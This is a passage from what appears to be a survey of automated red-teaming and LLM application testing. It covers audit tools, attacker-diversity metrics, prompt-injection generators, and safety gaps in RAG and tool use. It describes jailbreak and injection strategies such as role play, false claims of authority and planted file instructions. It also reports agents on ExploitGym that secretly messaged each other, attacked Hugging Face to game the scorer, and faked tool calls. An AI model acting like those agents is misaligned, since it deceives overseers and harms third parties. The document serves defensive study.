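The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Bloom does not roll conversations back, so this rate is easier to interpret than a Petri score. The rate still depends on the scenarios, which do not reflect how often such situations arise in real use. Bloom invents new scenarios for each run, so Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting its settings with every result.

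A validation test of Bloom compared models instructed to behave in ten unusual ways with the same models without those instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model also displayed at a high rate. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviours that a model shows readily, but rare or hidden behaviours would be a harder test.

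The results depend heavily on which models act as the judge and the user. Claude Opus 4.1's scores as judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, while the next best of the 11 judges reached 0.75. One target had instructions to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, this target scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points when other models played the user. A low elicitation rate may mean only that the model playing the user was not good at bringing out the behaviour.

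Bloom is now also part of the Petri project. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a new version that runs on Petri's system of auditors and targets.

### What white-box access adds

With black-box access, the loop sees only the text of a reply. White-box access provides a finer signal, because a program can calculate the probability of a wrong answer even when the model answers correctly. Suppose one message gives the support assistant a 2% chance of wrongly refusing a refund and another gives it a 20% chance. A tester would need an average of 50 runs to see a failure with the first message and five with the second. With access to the probabilities, one calculation for each message would show which is more promising. (Some commercial services also reveal these probabilities, though not the model's other internal values.)

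A program can use gradients to estimate which changes to a prompt's tokens would make a chosen answer more likely, so it does not have to try every change. The resulting prompts often contain strings of characters that no customer would type. They can reveal a weakness to deliberate attack, but they are less useful for finding ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers about refunds.

Internal values can also help a tester work out what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) examined this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An investigator agent could talk to each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each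 tool and counted a run as successful if any guess was correct.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. White-box tools helped mainly on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against admitting it. On these models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

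In one case, labelled features from a sparse autoencoder helped the agent detect opposition to AI regulation, raising its success from one of 16 runs to eight. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a black-box tool that used many different prompts and made the model begin its answers with chosen words. Another white-box tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. It reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

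Black-box tools that sent many varied prompts performed best overall, with success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%. Two of them need more control than an ordinary chat service provides, such as the ability to send text without the usual user and assistant markers. All the behaviours were planted, so the results may not carry over to faults that develop during normal training.

### Fixed and adaptive probing on the same models

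A fair comparison of fixed and adaptive probing would use the same target models, judge and number of queries. The study by Krishna and colleagues provides part of this comparison, because garak's library includes both human-written role-play jailbreaks and attacks from TAP, the adaptive method that keeps the best revisions. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Role-play jailbreaks | TAP |
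|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.0% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 26.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.6% | 48.1% |
| Llama Nemotron 49B (reasoning) | 65.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 26.1% | 40.7% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 31.3% | 81.5% |

TAP did better on three models and worse on the other three. But all its percentages are multiples of 1/27, which would fit nine stored prompts with three replies each. If so, the program replayed attacks from an earlier search instead of adapting them to each model. That could explain why the results vary so much, and it would mean the table compares two fixed libraries of prompts.

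*AuditBench* shows more clearly how breadth and adaptation interact. In one condition, the investigator agent could read summaries of 50 Petri audits, which Sheshadri and colleagues had selected from runs with 106 standard seed instructions. Its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Those seeds mostly involved high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often. The effect varied by behaviour. The summaries helped the agent find models that agreed with users' errors (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but made it worse at finding excessive concern for animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

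The best tool in that study, with a success rate of 58.0%, had a second model write a varied batch of prompts and returned all the replies to the agent. When the agent wrote the prompts for the same technique itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. The gain therefore came from sending many different prompts and having an agent that could follow up on the results. It may also reflect more queries, because the 25,000-token limit did not include tool output.

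Conversation length can change a test's conclusion. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data, with 1,500 audits per version. One kind of filtering reduced concerning behaviour in audits of up to 30 turns, but in audits of up to 10 turns it showed no benefit and scored slightly worse than no filtering.

Ahlqvist and colleagues compared two ways of using extra computation in an audit, at roughly similar cost. Their method improved each action over 30 turns, while the alternative ran for 235 turns spread over a median of five to nine branches, depending on the target. The most concerning branch of the longer audits scored higher than the improved 30-turn audits on all three models tested, but was much less realistic. Part of its higher score comes from choosing the worst of several branches. Even so, more branches would be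 better for finding as many failures as possible, while more realistic audits would be better if the tester worries that the model behaves well only because it detects a test.

The attacker's skill can matter more than the loop it runs in. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested coding agents with an auditor model trained for the purpose. On Claude Haiku 4.5, this auditor scored 82.1 for harm and risk, with no refusals, while Petri scored 13.0. Petri still scored only 12.9 when given the same tasks and role-play instructions, along with a stronger auditor. The auditor's training may not account for the whole difference, because the ANCHOR auditor worked with real products whose actions had real effects, while Petri simulated the tools.

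## How probe generators are kept from repeating one attack

Training an attacker model, as the ANCHOR study did, can make it much better at causing failures. It can also make the attacker repeat itself, so that a long list of failures reveals only one weakness.

### Why rewarding success alone leads to repetition

Attacker models are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes many prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, point out that this process does not reward searching for other prompts that would work equally well. Once the attacker finds a few effective prompts, training reinforces them until the attacker writes little else.

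A small advantage is enough to cause this. Suppose an attacker uses role play and false claims of authority equally often. Role play succeeds in 30% of attempts and false claims in 20%. If each round of training multiplies each attack's share in proportion to its success rate, role play will be about 58 times as common as false claims after ten rounds (1.5¹⁰), even though false claims still work as often as before.

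A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attacks written for the same goal. Each attack gets a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training then uses its advantage,

A = (r − average r of the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group).

If four of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. A success gets 1.73 whether it is a new attack or a copy of an old one.

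Repetition also matters because developers train models to resist the attacks that generators find. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a case in which developers added generated prompt injections, most of them based on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Measuring variety among successes

Suppose two testers each send 250 probes and cause 100 failures. The first tester's successes all use role play, while the second succeeds ten times with each of ten types of attack. Both have an attack success rate of 40%, so a measure of variety has to use the share p_k of successes that belong to each type k.

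He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use two such measures. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two successes drawn at random (with replacement) are of different types:

D = 1 − Σ p_k².

The other is normalised entropy, the 0-to-1 score described earlier, used here to measure the variety of attack types rather than answer types.

For the first tester, both are 0. For the second, D = 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.90, the highest possible value with ten types, and the entropy is 1. Two further campaigns show how the measures differ:

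| 100 successes | Types found | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of one type | 1 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of each type | 10 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50 of each of two types | 2 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 82 of one type, 2 of each of the others | 10 of 10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The Gini-Simpson index depends mostly on the most common types, because squaring makes small shares almost zero. So it ranks the last campaign, where one attack dominates, below the third. Entropy gives more weight to rare types and ranks the last campaign higher. The number of types is the same in the last campaign and the second.

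Entropy also depends on how many types the tester lists. If the list had 20 types, the second tester's entropy would fall to 0.77 (ln 10 / ln 20), while the Gini-Simpson index would stay at 0.90.

### Three remedies from 2024

Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty. Their attacker learns to increase

R(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) − λ₃ log π(x) − βK,

where R(y) is how harmful the reply y is. B₁ falls as the prompt x shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. The fourth term rewards randomness, since π(x) is the chance that the attacker writes x, and the last keeps the prompts close to natural language. The λs and β set the balance. A repeated prompt loses its novelty, so the attacker has to move on. Against GPT-2, this method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, with more varied prompts. Against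 models trained to follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies.

But new wording is not necessarily a new attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which attackers earned diversity rewards by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant openings. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on earlier prompts increase variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

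Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used an archive instead. It is a grid of ten risks, such as fraud, and ten styles, such as role play, with room for one prompt in each of the 100 cells. The program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts are weak.
2. Have a model rewrite the prompt for the new cell's risk and style.
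3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. Keep whichever prompt led to the less safe reply.

A very effective prompt can therefore fill only one cell at a time. Each cell holds one prompt, and after 2,000 rounds about 92% of the cells in the archives for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B held a prompt that succeeded.

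A nearly full archive can still be repetitive. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the program reused effective prompts in many cells. The program chooses the cell before writing the prompt. One of the two classifiers used to measure success checks whether the reply fits the cell's risk, but neither checks whether the prompt fits the cell's style.

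Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated what an attack is for from how it works. A language model first generates many goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and earns more for an attempt that differs from its earlier ones:

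R_div = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt).

Before measuring similarity, the program removes the part of each embedding that represents the goal, leaving mainly the style. It multiplies the diversity reward by the reward for success, so an attack that scores zero on either gets no reward. The results below are for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity scores are based on distances between embeddings, and higher scores mean the attacks are more varied.

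| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model, without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals and style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method kept most of the success rate of training for success alone, and its attacks were far more varied. But it was trained to increase the style measure in the last column, which gives it an advantage on that measure. The table counts any reply that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as a success. Judged by the goals' own questions, only 3% of the attacks succeeded, so the attacks had little to do with the attacker's goals. Results with the novelty reward were unstable, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three training runs, and the attacks still looked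 much alike to a human reader.

### More recent rewards

*CoFiBreak* (2026) addresses the same confusion between goals and styles. Two prompts about different harms can have distant embeddings even if they use the same trick. The method therefore rewards the attacker for using more strategies from a fixed list and for varying content that does not come from the goal. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the best rival method, but it cannot add new strategies to the list during training.

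Diversity rewards can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a penalty for similar attacks slightly lowered success on the kinds of tasks used in training and raised it on others. But training failed completely when the penalty was added to the settings that had worked best without it.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) used GRPO to train an attacker and a defender together. The attacks became less varied, even though a defender that learns to resist one attack should in principle push the attacker towards others. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem.

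### How variety falls during training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this result in November 2026 with a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 attacker and a smaller Phi-4-mini defender. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from its successes, then did so again, and then the defender trained on attacks that had worked. After each attacker update, Tava had it write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. If d_b is the average embedding distance between the attacks for request b, the attack diversity retention is

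ADR = (sum of d_b after training) / (sum of d_b before training).

A value of 0.75 means that the attacks have lost a quarter of their original spread. After 12 rounds, the three runs had these results:

| Run | ADR (95% interval) | Success of first attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% → 77% |

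In two runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level. ADR first dropped below 0.75 only after 10 to 12 of the 24 attacker updates, so a tester who checked variety early in training could easily have missed the problem.

Runs with similar ADR values can also narrow in different ways. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families. By the last update, 79% of run 1's successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while run 3's four most common families had shares of 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. These shares give Gini-Simpson indices of about 0.36 for run 1 and 0.74 for run 3, although the two runs had nearly the same ADR. Run 3's attacks probably became more alike within each family.

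ADR fell partly because the attacks roughly doubled in length in runs 1 and 3, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ADR values to between 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that reached above 0.75.

The evidence is consistent but limited. It comes from only three runs, all with the same two models and the same 26 test requests, and the decision to stop came after Tava had seen the results up to the 22nd update. There was also no comparison with a different reward or a fixed defender.

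A second study that month, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), added a fixed defender. After 12 iterations, ADR was 0.496 with the fixed defender and 0.891 with one that kept learning, so a changing defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Attacks most similar to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most similar to earlier failures. Rewarding an attacker only for success therefore favors attacks similar to those that have already worked.

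### AutoPI

Damianakis and Psounis's program AutoPI builds variety into the search instead of the training. It uses a taxonomy of prompt injection methods with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each test scenario, it starts with a standard attack, tries one injection for every sub-technique, and then reworks each failure up to three times using a judge's feedback. It stops at the first success and makes at most 529 attempts (1 + 132 × 4).

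A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful injection. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each injection from its text alone, and at least two must agree on a label. The table compares two versions of AutoPI with two other programs on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates are for equal amounts of compute, but the technique counts come from longer runs.

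| Program | Scenarios with a success | Techniques covered | Average covered by 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, reworking only the standard attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 | 16.5 |

Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, succeeded in the most scenarios, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI's broad search covered nine more techniques than PIMiner. At 98 successes each, AutoPI's lead shrank to 2.5 techniques, so many of the extra techniques must have been rare among its successes.

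AutoPI generates its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure their variety, so the measure could favour it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared embeddings of the attacks. Over all scenarios, AutoPI's attacks were slightly more varied than PIMiner's with one embedding model and less varied with another. They were more varied with both models when the researchers excluded scenarios in which the standard attack had already worked. This supports the claim that AutoPI finds more variety, but its advantage is smaller than 31 against 22 suggests.

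Counting labels can also overstate the coverage of long attacks. On a second benchmark, PIMiner's successful injections had an average of five technique labels, compared with fewer than two for AutoPI's. One success can therefore count as covering five techniques even if only one of them made the attack work.

A model may also be vulnerable to attacks that the probes did not cover. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to faking turns in the conversation.

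### ASPIRE and AutoRedClaw

ASPIRE counts a cell as covered when at least one test succeeds for its combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place where the agent reads the injection. For example, a false action item in a calendar might make an agent send an unauthorised email. The program maps how text could travel from places like the calendar to the agent's actions. It then uses one model to look for new combinations (Explore) and another to confirm and extend promising ones (Exploit).

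| Version | Success rate | Combinations found |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The Exploit version had a higher success rate than the other single-model version but found fewer than a third as many combinations. The full program may have benefited from running more tests, since each model could propose up to eight per round.

Defences can also rank differently by success rate than by coverage. Adding PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 42.0%, while adding MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON eliminated more of the distinct combinations (18.8%, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard), according to Damianakis and Psounis.

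Variety in one part of a combination does not guarantee variety in another. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, the entropy was 0.78 for methods and 0.90 for consequences. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.77 for methods but only 0.59 for consequences.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants such as OpenClaw that keep instructions, memories and skills in files between tasks. Its main grid pairs nine risks with 12 attack strategies, making 108 cells. A cell is covered once the program has a successful attack for it. The program also records whether each attack plants harmful instructions or tests instructions already planted, and which of five kinds of file it uses, which brings the total to 1,080 combinations.

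Without guidance, the generator tends to return to a few pairings. AutoRedClaw therefore keeps a summary of its earlier attacks, including the number for each pairing and the scenarios and phrases that recur. The generator must favour neglected pairings and avoid those scenarios and phrases. Within the first 500 successful attacks, it covered more than 95 of the 108 pairings when the instructions were already planted and more than 65 when the attack had to plant them. The main experiments did not test a version without the summary, so they cannot show how much it helped.

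### Why the scores are not comparable

AutoPI's 31 of 34 techniques and AutoRedClaw's 95 of 108 pairings are both about 90%, but they measure different things because AutoPI's list contains only ways to construct an injection, while AutoRedClaw's also includes the injection's harmful effects. ASPIRE creates its combinations for each agent, so its 96 combinations are not out of a fixed total. Among other archives, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) pairs strategies with encodings, and *T-MAP* (2026) pairs risks with styles. *T-MAP* also warns that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

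The same successful attacks can get very different scores depending on how the list of categories divides them. If the first tester's 100 role-play attacks used ten characters equally often, dividing role play by character would raise the Gini-Simpson index from 0 to 0.90. Damianakis and Psounis propose their taxonomy as a shared list for this reason. They labelled every program's attacks in the same way, so the scores within their study are comparable.

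A shared list can still be incomplete. AutoPI's taxonomy does not cover where an attacker places an injection, so even a score of 34 out of 34 would not show whether placement matters. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise limits its coverage result to the 25 combinations of edit type and size it examined. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by their text instead of using a fixed grid, so it may count two differently worded versions of one trick as separate groups.

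An "Other" category may not reveal which attack families are missing from a list. Tava's program labelled a successful attack "Other" only if its similarity to all seven family descriptions was below 0.25. None of the 6,177 successes in the comparison of early and late attacks met that condition. The seven families may have been complete, or the threshold may have been too low for a new kind of attack to be labelled "Other".

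## What is missed when the model is tested alone

ASPIRE, AutoPI and AutoRedClaw attack agents that have tools and files, but most of the methods described earlier send prompts to a model on its own. Testing a model alone leaves out everything a product adds to it, such as hidden instructions, retrieved documents, filters, memory and tools. These additions can prevent failures that the test found and can cause others that it could not have found.

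### What an isolated test takes for granted

Suppose the library sends its test prompts directly to the model it has chosen for its chat assistant. The results carry over to the finished assistant only if six assumptions hold:

- The prompt arrives unchanged. In the finished assistant, other software adds the library's rules and opening hours to every question, and a filter may block the question altogether.
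- One turn is enough. A user whose request for a neighbour's loans fails may try again three messages later, posing as a relative.
- The model remembers nothing. If the assistant has saved a note that the user works at the library, the note may affect its answers for weeks.
- No tool acts on the output. The isolated model can only write that it will renew a book, but the assistant may renew the wrong one.
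- The version stays fixed. In practice, the supplier may update the model, and the library may reword its rules or replace its documents.
- The model answers a test as it would answer a user. It may instead recognise the test and behave differently.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, the paper by Ma and colleagues that also proposed embedding and category coverage, divides an application into three layers. The system shell is mostly ordinary software, such as the user interface and the code that calls tools. Prompt orchestration combines the user's message with instructions, documents and earlier conversation. The inference core is the model itself, with its settings and safety mechanisms. Ordinary software tests work well on the shell, and AI security research concentrates on the core, so prompt orchestration gets comparatively little attention. Faults can also cross layers. For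 example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the prompt and cause the model to give a strange answer.

The paper describes four mismatches between existing tests and real applications:

- Tests treat a single input as the unit, but an agent's behaviour comes from a chain of prompts, stored information and sometimes several agents.
- Tests assume a direct path from input to output, but a real request may pass through retrieval, tools and earlier turns.
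- Common scores, such as word overlap and coverage, are poor at distinguishing one kind of behaviour from another.
- Most testing happens before release, but prompts, models and document collections keep changing afterwards.

This analysis includes no experiments, so it does not show how often each mismatch makes a test misleading. Other researchers have measured some of these effects by running the same requests with and without parts of a system.

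### Failures that the system prevents

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested jailbreaks against filters on both the prompt and the reply, as in many products. Nearly every jailbreak technique was detected by at least one filter, so earlier tests of models alone may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. But a product with only one of these filters would probably catch fewer attacks than all of them combined. Filters also block some harmless requests, and Xin and colleagues found room for a better balance between missing attacks and blocking harmless requests.

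With a filter on the replies, the chance that a failure reaches the user is

P(model fails) × P(filter misses the failure, given that the model fails).

If 20% of probes make the model fail and the filter misses 10% of those failures, 2% of probes succeed against the system. The 10% miss rate must be measured on the replies to these probes, because a filter that catches 90% of harmful text in general may catch much less of it when an attack makes the model answer in code.

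Testers can make this comparison with *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which can run on either a bare model or a guarded system. It sends each prompt in its original form and in one or more altered forms, and its developers expect guarded systems to resist better. But it leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns, so even a test of the whole system can depend on the assumption that one turn is enough. The audits in *Alignment Forecasting* showed that stopping after 10 turns instead of 30 can change which model looks safer.

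### Failures that retrieved documents cause

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that adding documents can change test results in either direction. Jailbreaks that worked on a model alone failed when the prompt also contained documents. But when asked harmful questions without a jailbreak, most models gave unsafe answers more often with documents than without them.

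The experiment used 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models, all released in 2023 or 2024. In the RAG version, each model also received five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of answers that a judge model labeled unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
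| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of questions, although only 5.3% of the sets of document paragraphs it received were unsafe. Of the unsafe answers, 82% followed safe documents. Sometimes the model misused harmless information, for example by turning an article about police use of GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

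Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 categories of harm without documents, and in all 16 with them. Testing the model alone with prompts in every category would have given a full coverage score but revealed no unsafe answers in nine of the categories.

The instruction to answer from the documents may account for part of the change, since the models tested alone received a different instruction. But the results were nearly the same when the models could also use their own knowledge, and unsafe answers became more common as the number of documents increased.

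In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the effects of different kinds of document. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, or with unrelated documents. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Unrelated |
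|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Documents containing the answer made every model more likely to give it, partly because the models may have lacked the information without them. Documents on the same topic had mixed effects, and unrelated ones nearly eliminated correct answers. In separate ratings of harm, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered the same topic. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, it refused without documents, but with documents on the topic it wrote that they did not contain the answer and then listed steps.

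The low figures for unrelated documents do not mean that the models had become safer, because the only reason given in many refusals was that the documents lacked the information. The same model might comply once a search found a better document. Like An and colleagues, the study found that results without retrieval are an unreliable guide to results with it, but it gives much weaker support to their finding that safe documents make models less safe. Each model answered the questions only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

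### Files and hidden instructions

Software can also change the material before the model receives it. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) uploaded the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV to document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. They used 1,000 cases from four datasets, with three runs per format. In 41% of comparisons, at least two formats led to different decisions.

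Some of these differences are probably random, since a model can change its answer even when the format stays the same. The changes in accuracy are stronger evidence that format matters. On questions from US medical exams, switching from plain text to CSV lowered accuracy by 52 percentage points with OpenAI's service, which used GPT-4o, and by 25 points with Anthropic's, which used Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy fell by 1 point with Google's service and rose by nearly 2 with Alibaba's. On a set of healthcare cases, average accuracy across the four services was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV.

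The study compares four formats inside complete services; it does not compare a bare model with a service. But plain text is the format closest to an ordinary prompt, so a tester who used only text prompts would have missed the drop. A tester who compares only average accuracy can also miss changes. With Anthropic's service, Markdown and JSON gave similar accuracy on the medical questions (55% and 57%), yet 16% of the individual decisions differed.

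Testing the model alone also misses contradictions in the product's own instructions. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents. A system prompt contains the developer's instructions to the model and comes before the user's first message. The longest of the three, Claude Code's, had 1,490 lines. One part instructed the model always to use a task-list tool, but the section on saving code changes instructed it never to use that tool. In Gemini CLI, Mason found that each module's instructions worked separately, but the agent could lose stored information when it summarised a long conversation. Google later fixed a symptom of this fault. A test would expose the fault only if it ran long enough to trigger a summary. Mason analysed the prompts without running the agents, so the study does not show how often these faults affect users.

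### Refusing in words but acting anyway

A model that can use tools may refuse a harmful request in writing and carry it out anyway. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared refusals in chat with tool use across 2,304 prompts and five models. In the worst cases, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. Its refusal rate in chat was therefore a poor guide to whether its actions were safe.

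The study also looked for a cause inside the models. In four of the five, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal is not a full explanation.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A judge that read only the reply would count all of these as passes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also found such cases, and instructions to act safely reduced but did not eliminate them. Some of the calls may have come before the refusal. That order might change how a tester interprets the model's intentions, but the harm to a person whose private records were retrieved is the same.

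Training a model to refuse harmful requests in writing can sometimes reduce its harmful tool calls too. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports this effect in some models after training on 80 written refusals mixed with 80 harmless exchanges. With Llama 3.2 3B, however, the rate of tool calls for harmless requests also fell, to 80.7%. A tester therefore has to check that the model still calls tools for harmless requests after such training, as well as that the harmful calls have stopped.

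### Agents that worked together and studied their test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program using a specified weakness. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the run with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how many of the agents found a way to communicate.

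Mistakes in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible, and these agents looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they shared a service for installing software and began leaving messages for one another in its storage. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

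Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed much of this behaviour. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the group, for example by trying to shut down the program they had to attack. METR believes the group reached goals that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though it had no experiment to confirm this. The route between the agents was also part of the test environment, so no set of prompts sent to the model alone could have included it. The incident is a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary products, because the model that contributed most to it was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

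The agents also knew they were in a test. They had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check a record of their actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample were interested in tampering with that record. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls the agents had faked, although the fakes METR noticed were small trials. An oracle that relies on an agent's record of its actions can therefore be wrong if the agent can alter that record.

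Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. On ExploitGym, it led the agents to try to trick the scorer. Greater realism in the Petri audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues likewise made one model look safer and another less safe.

A larger test suite does not correct the error that recognition causes. Suppose a model fails in 5% of conversations that it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, its measured failure rate will be

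0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%.

Running more of the same tests would measure the 1.4% more precisely, but would not bring it any closer to 5%.

### What isolated tests are still good for

Isolated tests are much faster to run in large numbers, because a single reply from a model usually takes far less time than an agent's full run. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which agents took between 4.9 and 26 seconds for each action. The difference matters most for rare failures, which take many runs to detect. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 runs. A guide from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information and media technology, estimates about 10,000, but that many runs would have only a 63% chance of producing even one failure. If each run took ten actions at 4.9 seconds each, running 92,000 of them in sequence would take 52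 days.

Isolated tests also help to locate faults, and they are easier to repeat because a new web page or an updated document collection cannot change the result. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the source of that estimate, recommends testing the whole finished application and then its components, which include the filters, the system prompt, the search system and the model. Testers can run each component separately, or remove it and see how the whole application changes.

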